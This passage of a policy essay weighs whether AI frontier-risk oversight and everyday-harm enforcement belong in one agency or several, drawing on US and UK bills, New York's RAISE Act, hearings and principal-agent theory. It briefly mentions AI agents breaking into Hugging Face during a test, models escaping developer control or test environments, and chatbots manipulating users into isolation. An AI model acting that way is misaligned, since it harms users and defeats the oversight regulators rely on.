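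According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would allow the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, but would bar every other federal agency from suspending one. The FTC could presumably still fine a developer whose model deceived consumers, but could not take the model off the market. The draft would therefore leave present-day harms to existing agencies while taking away one of their remedies.

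### Where to draw the line

Separate bodies need a rule for which cases go where. The proposals use at least six, and each of them has cases that it handles badly:

| Dividing line | Who uses it | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | ControlAI's US plan; the U.S. Senate bill | A smaller model that gives usable weapons advice |
| What the model can do | ControlAI's UK bill | A companion chatbot that persuades lonely users to cut off their families |
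| Severity of the harm | Anthropic's draft, for halting a model | A fraud that takes $1,000 from each of two million people |
| Size of the developer | Anthropic's framework, for deciding who has duties | A start-up with a dangerous model |
| How people use the system | Owen | A fault in one model that causes harm in several sectors |
| Function, such as testing or punishing | OpenAI's blueprint | A failed test that no agency has the power to act on |

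Many bills rely on computing power because it is easy to check before anyone uses a model. AI Now objected that the 10^26 threshold, which an earlier US executive order also used, lay just above the largest model at the time, so it exempted every model people were using. Computing power is also a poor guide to where a model will be used. ControlAI's plan addresses part of the problem by banning some behaviour, such as breaking into outside systems, in models of any size.

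A test based on what models can do tracks the danger more closely but also covers some everyday products. The UK bill lists four skills that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. One is manipulating people into acts that foreseeably cause serious harm, including "sustained social isolation". The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against improving that skill, so a law against superintelligence could cover a company that makes companion chatbots because of something its product already does to users.

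Most people separate the two missions by severity. Under Anthropic's draft, a model could be halted only if it risked causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to be foreseeable and near, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. The fraud in the table would do $2 billion of damage but would not qualify unless it involved a cyberattack. Officials would also have to estimate deaths and damage in advance, then defend the estimate in court.

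Rules about company size are simpler. In Anthropic's framework, the duties apply to developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, requires both $500 million in revenue from a system and more than $100 million in training costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill apparently would not have covered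 it.

A government can combine these lines by using computing power or company size to decide who must register and submit to tests, and severity of harm to decide when an agency may halt a model. Companies can work out for themselves whether they meet a threshold for computing power or size. Anthropic has proposed roughly this. A mistake about who must register would then give a company unnecessary paperwork or leave a small developer untested, while a mistake about when to halt a model could lead to deaths or shut down a safe product.

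Dividing the work by function avoids having to sort cases by mission. One agency could test a model for both weapons advice and bias, and others could act on the results. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework partly follows this approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, set standards for frontier models, and it also covers children's use of AI and "consequential decisions" about people. The framework does not yet specify who would enforce any of it, and an aide to her committee said it might become more than one bill.

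### One budget and too few testers

With separate agencies, two heads would argue over money with the finance ministry, whereas the director of a combined agency would divide it internally. Separation has some value, because each mission would have its own budget line and a head who can protest in public if it shrinks, but it does not produce more money. The Senate bill gives the Energy Department a new testing programme without new funds, so work on catastrophic risk would have to compete for money with the department's work on energy and nuclear weapons instead of with bias cases.

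The shortage of testers is harder to overcome. Khan writes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its present budget, and that expert staff would be harder to afford than computing power. US lawmakers have proposed giving powers over frontier models to the Commerce Department, Homeland Security, the Energy Department, the NSA and a new independent agency. If Congress passed several of these bills, the agencies would compete for the same few experts even before anyone hired testers for bias. A shortage of testers leads directly to the release of untested models under rules like those in Gottheimer's bill and OpenAI's blueprint, which let a developer release a model if the review is late. Gottheimer's bill sets the deadline at 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

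Some duplication is useful because methods for testing frontier models are immature, and a second team may find what the first missed. Arnold and Toner also show that doomers and ethicists need many of the same things, including skilled public staff, better ways to measure what AI systems do, and independent auditors. Two agencies could pay for those together. But Arnold and Toner's main worry is political. They argue that industry lobbyists get their way while the two camps fight each other, and two agencies that each defended their own budget might continue the fight.

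With two agencies, each can also assume the other is acting. Suppose a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager advice on poisons. The consumer regulator might think the frontier agency had tested the model's knowledge of chemistry, while the frontier agency, also following its remit, had tested only for chemical weapons and regarded self-harm as a consumer matter. A law could reduce this risk by requiring each agency to refer such cases and confirm who has taken them. AI Now suggests that a new agency may need the authority to exchange confidential information with other enforcers, within set limits. The UK bill's restriction on information would prevent much of that exchange, so the bill's supporters would have to choose between reassuring developers and letting agencies share evidence.

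In the US, a similar gap could open between the states and the federal government. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and Khan expects years of disputes over where those risks end and ordinary consumer protection begins. Khan is more worried that Congress will cancel the state laws before CAISI can do the work. A Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. That would close the gap, but it would also give opponents of the pause a reason to set up an agency quickly, whether or not it can do the job.

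Separation sometimes has more to do with jurisdiction than with either mission. Some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special committee on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A committee that oversees the Commerce Department has an interest in giving that department new powers, and a homeland security committee has an interest in doing the same for its own. Congress could therefore create several AI agencies without deciding that separation was the better design.

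## The case for a middle course: protected units, shared testing and coordination

Supporters of a middle course argue that the number of agencies matters less than who controls staff, money and priorities. Suppose one country has two AI agencies, one for present-day harms such as biased hiring tools and one for frontier models, but the same minister sets both budgets and can move staff between them by letter. A second country has a single agency, but its frontier unit has its own income, its own chief and a legal duty that nobody else in the agency can suspend. A politician who wanted to take staff or money from frontier work would find it easier in the first country.

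Some middle-course arrangements protect a unit inside a larger agency, and others let separate agencies share work or influence each other's decisions.

### Protecting a unit inside an agency

In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank on technology and national security, drafted a memo on where to put a new AI authority. *Options for an AI Governance Entity* compares a standalone agency, an office inside an existing agency and a unit in the White House. The office would probably cost less than a new agency and could use its host's expertise and legal powers, but the host's older mission might narrow the office's focus. The memo covers high-consequence uses of AI in general, but an office for frontier models inside a consumer regulator would face the same risk.

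A ring-fenced budget is money that an agency may spend only on a stated purpose. If a legislature gives an agency $100 million and reserves $30 million of it for testing frontier models, the agency's head cannot use that $30 million to clear a backlog of bias complaints, as they often could without the reservation. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that courts could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had given the service a lump sum and had not set aside any of it for the programme.

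An agency head can still undermine a ring-fenced budget by charging the unit a large share of the rent, or by leaving its vacancies unfilled so that the money goes unspent. Even a well-funded unit may wait months for the signature it needs to open a case if the agency's leaders are focused on other work.

Two heads of equal rank would solve the signature problem, since each could hire staff and open cases without asking the other. But they might disagree about the same model. For example, a developer might add safeguards that block most dangerous questions about viruses but also reject many harmless questions from people who write imperfect English. One head would want the model released with those safeguards, and the other would want them fixed first. If the minister breaks the tie, the minister sets priorities again. A minister can also weaken one mission by leaving its head's post vacant.

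A legislature can instead write a separate duty for each mission into law. The wording matters because a court can enforce a duty to review every incident report within 30 days, whereas a duty to "have regard to" safety mostly obliges officials to show that they considered it. Later duties may also compete with earlier ones. In February 2026 an MP asked two British regulators how they would balance protection from AI harms against their newer duty to consider economic growth. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they could achieve both if they deployed their resources in the right way. That may be true, but it leaves the regulator to decide how to deploy them.

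Separate annual reports make neglect of a unit easier to see if they show how many of its posts the agency filled, how many of its staff worked on something else and how long its cases waited. A legislature needs these figures to tell whether other work is displacing the unit's, because a count of incidents shows only how busy the unit was.

### New York's office inside a financial regulator

New York will soon try several of these arrangements. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and puts an office for frontier models inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office's statutory work covers only catastrophic risk.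 The Act uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill and counts only harm from a single incident.

The funding rule is the strongest protection. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large frontier developers to share the cost of administering the Act. The department therefore has no legal basis for charging them for its work on car insurance, and it saves little by cutting an office that they pay for. But the Act sets no minimum budget or number of staff, so if the superintendent, who runs the department, assigns three people to the office, the developers pay for only those three. They also pay "indirect costs", which could include a generous share of the department's overheads.

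The office can write its own rules, whereas California's law, according to DWT, gives its agency no such broad authority. From January 2028 the office must also report every year to the governor and to leaders of both parties in the legislature. The report must cover safety incidents and any changes the office recommends to the Act, but not staffing, so if half the office spent the year on insurance work, lawmakers might not learn of it from the report. The office answers to the superintendent, and the Act does not provide for a separately appointed head. Apparently nothing in the Act would stop a superintendent from moving staff out of the office.

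The department has plenty of other work it could move them to. In budget testimony in February, the acting superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, named her priorities as affordability, innovation and stability, and spoke at length about the cost of insurance. She described the planned Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS", her department, but the Act's wording suggests less independence, since it places the office within the department. Asrow also expected DIGIT to be the state's central body for digital safety. If it takes on online fraud or children's safety as well, the frontier work will compete with other work both within DIGIT and in the rest of the department.

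Her testimony also contains some encouraging evidence. While she ran the department's research and innovation division, its virtual-currency team tripled, and the Insurance Frauds Bureau grew by 28% in the six months before she testified. A specialised team can evidently do well inside this regulator when the regulator's leaders want it to. But both examples also show how quickly those leaders can redirect staff, and a later superintendent could use the same freedom to shrink the RAISE office.

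The office is starting small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, became the office's first full-time employee in September, as deputy director. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that department staff with technology and cybersecurity experience were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff were due to join in the following months. Borrowing staff let the office start quickly, but their previous managers may want them back.

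A superintendent who lost interest in frontier models could not end enforcement alone. The state's elected attorney general, who is outside the department, brings the cases with the largest penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. She announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. But developers send their incident reports to the office, and the Act requires it only to consider passing them on to the attorney general.

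The choice of host may also make it easier for states to share safety reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange these confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. An office in a new agency would have had to build a secure channel or negotiate access to one.

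### A testing service for several regulators

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that a large language model's biases spread to every product built on it. The companies that use those products cannot check the model themselves. A bank regulator, a health regulator and an equality regulator may therefore all encounter the same fault. Engineers at a shared testing service could examine the model once and give all three regulators the results.

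In 2024 the institute proposed this kind of role for AISI, which would become part of a wider regulatory system and use its tests to support sector regulators. The institute also called for legal powers to inspect models and block unsafe ones, so that a bad test result would have consequences.

By October 2025 the institute's emphasis had shifted. Birtwistle told the committee that the government had dropped algorithmic bias from AISI's stated agenda. He stressed the need to fund and empower existing regulators, and suggested a framework law like the one for self-driving cars, which sets up the necessary institutions and lets them write the detailed rules later. He also proposed giving the government a reserve power to remove AI products from the market. This doesn't contradict the 2024 proposal, but it points to a weakness in it. Whoever controls a shared testing service can decide to stop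 testing for one of the missions, leaving the regulators that relied on it with no alternative.

Even a service that covers both missions needs a rule about whose request comes first. If it can run 20 large evaluations a year and first tests the 18 frontier models that developers release, an equality regulator that wants ten hiring tools tested will wait a long time. Charging for each test would favour the regulators with the most money over those that most need the service. Ofcom told the committee that it had around 60 AI and machine-learning experts of its own, while the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said that a lack of capacity limits its work on bias more than a lack of legal power. A law could instead reserve a share of the evaluations for each regulator.

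Regulators can also obtain tests without a public laboratory. Under a new data law, the Information Commissioner's Office will be able to require a technical report on an AI system from a third party and make the company pay for it. This power suits a single investigation better than routine monitoring, because the regulator must already suspect something. The testers would also be private firms that may want more work from the industry.

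The choice of staff affects how much developers trust a shared service. SCSP expected permanent employees to have fewer conflicts of interest but to cost more. Fellows on loan from companies would bring newer skills, but developers might hesitate to submit a product to people who could soon work for a competitor. A third option was a small core staff supported by a federally funded research centre, an outside institution that does research for the government.

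New York has chosen something close to that third option. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The initiative has $55 million in donations and capital. The superintendent does not employ the centre's staff and so cannot reassign them to insurance. But the centre cannot give developers orders, so its findings matter only if the office or the attorney general acts on them.

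### Consultation and coordination

A duty to consult gives one agency a say in another's decisions, and its strength depends on what happens when the consulted agency objects. British data-protection law requires organisations to consult the Information Commissioner's Office about some high-risk uses of personal data, but Malcolm told the committee that his office has "no veto as such". A stronger duty would require the deciding agency to give reasons for rejecting the advice, and the strongest would require the other agency's consent.

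*Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), by J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, examines how much such a voice can achieve. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses hydroelectric dams, and its officials had long put power generation ahead of fish. In 1986 Congress told the commission to give environmental concerns equal consideration. It also strengthened the role of the wildlife agencies, whose recommendations the commission had to adopt or give reasons for rejecting. DeShazo and Freeman found that the commission became more responsive to environmental concerns. They argue that a legislature can use outside agencies to lobby for a mission that the deciding agency would otherwise neglect. But because Congress also changed the commission's own duty, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the lobbying.

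An AI law could copy this arrangement by requiring a frontier regulator to consult the equality regulator about bias before approving a model's safeguards. The wildlife agencies had biologists who could argue with the commission about fish. The equality regulator would likewise need engineers who could read test results and reply before the deadline. Hiring them takes money, so a duty to consult works badly if the consulted agency is underfunded.

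The loosest arrangement is a coordinating body without powers of its own. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, formed in July 2020, brings together the regulators of communications, data protection, competition and finance. They have set up joint teams on subjects such as algorithms and encryption, according to Computer Weekly. The equality regulator is not a member, and Andrew Breeze of Ofcom described its work with the forum's members on fairness in AI as a one-off project.

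The Joint Committee asked three regulators on 4 February 2026 whether Britain needed more than this. Baroness Chakrabarti argued that no developed country would dream of doing without a medicines regulator, even though medicines also raise questions of privacy and human rights. Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator". The Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript shows more cautious answers:

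- Breeze said the choice depended on whether AI was more like medicines or more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly leave to the regulators of the sectors it affects. If there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.
- Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality regulator, wanted the government first to fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work. Her own budget had barely changed since 2012. She accepted that some areas might need additional regulation.
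- Malcolm explained his office's powers but did not say which arrangement he preferred.

The comparison with medicines is a good argument for checking products before sale, but a weaker one for a single regulator. Once a medicines regulator has approved a drug, other bodies deal with the hospital that gives the wrong dose or loses the patient's records. A specialised body could approve AI models in the same way and leave the rest to Ofcom and other regulators. Drugs are also easier to approve, because the manufacturer states what each one is for. The committee still recommended a single regulator.

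Coordination does not give regulators a power that none of them has. Breeze could not immediately think of an AI problem outside all three regulators' remits, but later in the hearing he said he knew of no British organisation that regulates misinformation that is legal but harmful to adults. Even if the forum's members discussed this misinformation every month, Parliament would still have to give one of them the authority to act on it.

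Coordination works better when several agencies each have part of the answer. To stop companies from playing regulators off against each other, Elizabeth Denham proposed letting regulators legally share information and carry out compulsory audits, so they could check whether a company had told each of them the same thing. A coordinator close to the head of government might get quicker cooperation. SCSP thought a White House unit would offer neutral ground, but it could not regulate anyone itself and would have limited influence over independent agencies.

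### Which devices bind

An agency head can shift resources by reassigning staff and delaying decisions, while a minister can often do so by setting budgets, choosing agency heads and reorganising departments. A safeguard that stops one may therefore not stop the other.

| Device | Does it bind the agency head? | Does it bind the minister? |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced budget set by law | Yes, apart from overheads and vacancies | Yes, until the legislature changes it |
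| Ring-fenced budget set by a minister | Yes | No |
| Two heads of equal rank | Yes, neither can take the other's staff | No, if the minister appoints both and sets their budgets |
| Specific legal duty | Yes, if a court can enforce it | Partly, since the minister may still withhold money |
| Separate annual report | No, but it can expose a shift | No, but it can expose a shift |
| Shared testing service | Only if the law reserves testing time | Only if the law fixes what the service must test |
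| Duty to consult | No, unless the other agency must consent | No, unless the law covers the minister's decisions too |
| Coordinating body without powers | No | No |

Writing a safeguard into law makes the largest difference. AISI has no basis in statute, so British ministers could move it to the Cabinet Office on their own authority. If an act of Parliament had fixed its home and duties, they would have needed Parliament's agreement. A government with a large majority would probably get it, but opponents could at least object in a debate and a vote.

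Firm protection makes it harder to move staff quickly, which agencies sometimes need to do. If AI agents were breaking into hospital networks, few people would want a budget rule to stop the bias team's engineers from helping. A law could let the agency head borrow protected staff for 60 days, provided she tells the legislature at once. The staff would then return to their unit unless the legislature voted for an extension.

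## Why one mission might crowd out the other

A rule that stops an agency head from reassigning one team's engineers is only worth having if she would otherwise reassign them. She might do so because she thinks little of the team's work, or because companies have won her over. Economists have found that an agency can also neglect one of its missions when everyone in it is honest and wants both to succeed, because outsiders see and reward some of its work more readily than the rest.

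### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who gives a worker several tasks but can measure only some of the results. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher who wants to earn more will spend more time on basic skills and less on everything else.

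In their model, the teacher finds effort burdensome, and the employer can add a bonus for test results to a fixed salary. The best size for the bonus depends on whether doing more of one kind of teaching makes the other harder or easier. If the two compete for the same hours, a large bonus does harm by drawing time away from the teaching the test doesn't measure, and the best bonus may be zero even if the test is perfectly accurate. If preparing one kind of lesson helps with the other, the employer can offer a larger bonus.

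Whether one kind of teaching crowds out the other depends only on how hard it is for the teacher to do both. Pupils may gain more from the two together than from either alone, but that does not make them easier to fit into a working week. By the same logic, supporters of a combined AI agency have to show that doing one mission makes the other easier for officials, as well as that society needs both.

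Government agencies rarely pay bonuses, but the law professor Eric Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applies the theory to them by looking at the rewards and punishments politicians can use instead. The US Congress can cut an agency's budget, narrow its remit or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. The President can block its plans and dismiss political appointees. These tools are cruder than a bonus and take up politicians' time, but agencies respond to them. Biber predicts that an agency will do too much of what is easy to measure and too little towards goals that are hard to measure and conflict with the measurable ones. This can happen even when officials agree with Congress, because Congress cannot be certain of their intentions. It judges the agency by what it can observe, and the agency adapts.

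### An illustration with invented numbers

The following example is an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An agency puts effort *a* into frontier models and effort *b* into everyday cases. It receives a reward, in budget, praise or promotions, of *r* for each unit of frontier work and *s* for each unit of everyday work. The burden of this work on the agency is (a² + b²)/2 + g·a·b. Because of the squares, each extra unit of work adds more burden than the one before, as it would if the agency had to ask tired staff to stay late.

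The number *g*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how work on one mission affects the cost of the other. A positive *g* means the work raises that cost, perhaps because both missions need the same testers, and a negative *g* means the work lowers it.

The agency adds work of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. For frontier work, that point comes when r = a + g·b, and for everyday cases when s = b + g·a. Solving the two equations together gives:

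a = (r − g·s)/(1 − g²)

b = (s − g·r)/(1 − g²)

In the table, the reward for everyday cases stays at 1 and only the reward for frontier work changes. In the last two rows, each mission has its own agency and neither affects the other's costs.

| Arrangement | Reward for frontier work (r) | Frontier work (a) | Everyday cases (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, g = 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One agency, g = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
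| One agency, g = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One agency, g = −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One agency, g = −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Two agencies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two agencies | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Suppose *g* is 0.5 and a frightening incident raises the reward for frontier work by half. Everyday work then falls by half, although ministers value it as much as before, because the extra frontier work makes each complaint harder to handle. If the reward doubles instead, the agency stops handling complaints altogether.

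When *g* is −0.5, one agency does twice as much of each kind of work as two separate agencies would, and a higher reward for frontier work also increases everyday work. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether *g* is positive or negative. Supporters of a combined agency expect its engineers to study a model once and use what they learn in both missions, which would make *g* negative, while supporters of separate agencies expect the missions to compete for the same staff.

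Both may be right about different tasks. Getting access to an unreleased model and learning how it works helps an agency test both its biases and its safeguards. A discrimination hearing and a virology test have little in common, though both take up the director's time. The sign of *g* may also change with the workload. A new laboratory can help both missions in its first year, but once every tester is fully booked, an extra evaluation for one mission delays work for the other. The illustration omits this change because it treats *g* as fixed.

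It also makes separate bodies look better than they would be by assuming that a split eliminates *g*. In practice, the two bodies would still compete to hire the same few testers.

An outsider could estimate the sign of *g* by watching what happens to one mission when the reward for the other suddenly rises. If the complaints backlog grows after a scare about frontier models, *g* is probably positive; if it shrinks, and the agency did not also get extra money for complaints, *g* may be negative.

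### Dividing the work by how easy it is to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom also model how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers, and find that each task should belong to only one of them. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the rest, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload. The employer can then push the first worker hard without drawing effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure.

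Using this to argue for separate bodies means assuming that all tasks compete equally for a worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom list that assumption among the model's limitations, and anyone who thinks that work on one AI mission makes the other easier has no reason to accept it. The model is also about workers, so two teams inside one agency might be enough if ministers could reward each team for its own results. The problem returns if the rewards go to the director, who can move staff between the teams.

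The model would also divide the work differently from the way supporters of separate bodies have in mind. It separates tasks by how easily they can be measured, and both present-day harms and catastrophic risks include easy and hard cases. Among present-day harms, fake nudes taken down are easy to count, but a hiring tool that quietly rejects older applicants may produce few complaints, because the applicants seldom learn why they failed. Among catastrophic risks, testers can score an AI system's attempts to break into a computer, but there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. An employer who followed the model would give fake nudes and hacking tests to one worker, and hidden discrimination and loss of control to the other.

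Another remedy in the same theory is to reward the measurable work less. Homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this is because a builder in a hurry would neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which homeowners cannot measure. A minister who cannot measure how well an AI agency prevents catastrophes could likewise stop judging it by the number of complaints it closes. However, in the illustration, cutting the reward for frontier work from 1.5 back to 1 halves frontier work, although it doubles everyday work. The remedy also relies on officials who will do a fair amount of unrewarded work, as the builder does in the model.

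Better measurement would make the choice easier, and an agency has some reason to develop it, but Biber gives several reasons why agencies often don't. Some goals, such as preserving the beauty of a landscape, depend on taste. Others can be measured, but at a price few agencies would pay. A researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking yearly changes in the population of one bird species in one US national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Measuring how often a hiring tool discriminates may be expensive, but testers can at least send it matched applications. Measuring how far an agency has reduced the chance of a catastrophe is harder, because people can normally observe only that no catastrophe happened.

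### Why a single mission can motivate staff

Officials also work hard because a good record helps their careers. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models this motive and finds that having several missions weakens it. For example, if a tester spent half the year on biological weapons and half on hiring software, with modest results in both, a future employer could not easily tell whether she lacked ability or time. The problem is worse if outsiders are unsure which missions an agency is pursuing. An agency for "AI safety" could easily have this problem, because people disagree about whether the term covers bias.

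Specialisation strengthens officials' incentives in the model, and Dewatripont and colleagues also argue that an agency staffed by professionals develops a sense of mission. Biber explains that public agencies often pay less than companies and can offer few bonuses, so they attract good people by giving them a cause they care about. AISI's recruiters face the same problem. Someone who would take a pay cut to help prevent a pandemic may not take one to check software that ranks CVs, and a discrimination lawyer may not take one to work on pandemic prevention. A combined body could still recruit both if it offered them work in different units.

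Agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy in the model. This could be a serious disadvantage for an AI regulator, which may have to stop a release that ministers want. But the model gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, and a small loss of independence might be worth accepting to get a shared laboratory.

An agency that is given several missions by a legislature may still favour one of them. *Bureaucracy* (1989), by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, which Biber cites, gives many examples. The FBI long gave bank robberies and kidnappings priority over drug dealing and organised crime, because they were easier to investigate and prosecute and because drug cases carried a risk of corruption and scandal. Wilson thought that a focused mission might be important for morale and performance. A combined AI agency might get this benefit for its favoured mission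 while the other suffered, whereas two agencies could each focus on one mission.

An agency with two missions often favours the older one. Biber argues that an agency which has long hired from one profession adapts slowly when the legislature gives it a new goal, as the US Forest Service did when Congress added wildlife to its work on timber. By that reasoning, New York's financial regulator is more likely to neglect frontier models than its older work. An institute built by weapons and computer-security experts would be more likely to neglect bias if a government added that to its mission.

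But separating missions can weaken coordination. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the US housing crash, policymakers reorganised the agencies involved to give each a sharper focus. The formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) supports part of their reasoning, since an agency performs worse when it is unsure which mission comes first. Yet combining competing missions can be better than separating them, because the tasks behind them may need coordination. For example, identity checks on people who ask about viruses involve a conflict between security and privacy. In the model, coordination matters most where unclear priorities do the most damage, so a government that splits an agency because its missions clash may lose the most coordination when it most needs it.

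### Which mission would lose

Biber's account suggests at first that catastrophic risk would lose out to everyday harms. An agency handling everyday cases can report how many complaints it closed, how much compensation it won and how long people waited. People whose complaints go unanswered can also write to their MP. Successful prevention leaves nothing to count, so the agency's director may find it hard to explain why she left 500 complaints unanswered to pay for a test that found nothing.

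But ministers also reward work that gets attention, and catastrophic risk gets a great deal of it. A model that breaks out of a test environment can make headlines for a week, while the 500th complaint about a hiring tool may not make the news. A minister who has just promised to keep humans in control of AI will ask the agency what it is doing about frontier models, and its director will want a good answer. Testing also lets the agency count the models it has examined and the flaws it has found, though neither count measures how much safer anyone is.

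The neglected mission may change from year to year. In a quiet year, complaints about present-day harms keep arriving, and the agency falls behind on frontier work. After a frightening incident, the director moves lawyers and engineers to frontier models, which delays work on the complaints. If those staff never go back, one incident can set the agency's priorities for years. A scandal over biased software could instead draw staff away from frontier work.

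An agency can also neglect the least visible work within each mission. If it is under pressure to show results, its work on present-day harms may focus on fake nudes rather than hidden discrimination. In its work on catastrophic risk, it may run more hacking tests and put off research on loss of control. Separate agencies would not solve this, because each would still choose which results to count.

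A government designing a combined agency has reason to protect both missions, because it is uncertain which one would crowd out the other. Setting aside money only for catastrophic risks would protect that work in quiet years, but after a scare about those risks, the agency could still divert resources from handling complaints about present-day harms.

### Does talk of catastrophe make people care less about everyday harm?

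Some critics make the broader claim that warnings about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) distract people from harm that AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested this claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

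In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would react to the content, not the writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment asked for all three ratings.

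Headlines about existential risk did not consistently lower people's concern about AI's immediate harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the third, where people rated every kind of outcome, people saw immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and the two as roughly equal in impact.

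One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large and immediate distraction effect. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, because each participant read only five and took part only once.

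*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners, suggests that the public may even care more about everyday harms than catastrophic ones. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. Voters may therefore give politicians more credit for work on present-day harms, even while ministers and security officials ask more often about frontier models.

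The commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's study to reject the claim that concern about catastrophic risks distracts from present harms. But people can worry a great deal about both kinds of risk, while the time an engineer spends on one test is unavailable for another. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made a more limited claim, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

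Public concern can influence an agency by changing what ministers reward. But in the illustration, the agency does less everyday work when frontier work becomes more rewarding, even though the reward for everyday cases stays the same. So even if Hoes and Gilardi are right that people care as much about biased software as before, an agency could still have moved half its bias team to frontier models. Checking whether this happened would require staff records and case backlogs from before and after a scare.

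## What older agencies with paired missions show

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a paired mission until 2013, and its records survive. It had to protect customers from unfair treatment by banks and keep the banks from collapsing. Unfair treatment hurts identifiable people every year, while the collapse of a large bank is rare but can damage much of the economy. Governments are considering a similar pairing for AI, but bank supervisors could study earlier collapses, and AI has no comparable catastrophes to study.

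### A bank collapse under a combined regulator

In October 2008 the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) could no longer fund itself, and the British government put £45.5 billion into it. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) is the account by its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), of the FSA's own part in the failure. One FSA team, and sometimes one person, had to check whether RBS held enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to pay its debts, and also whether it sold its products fairly.

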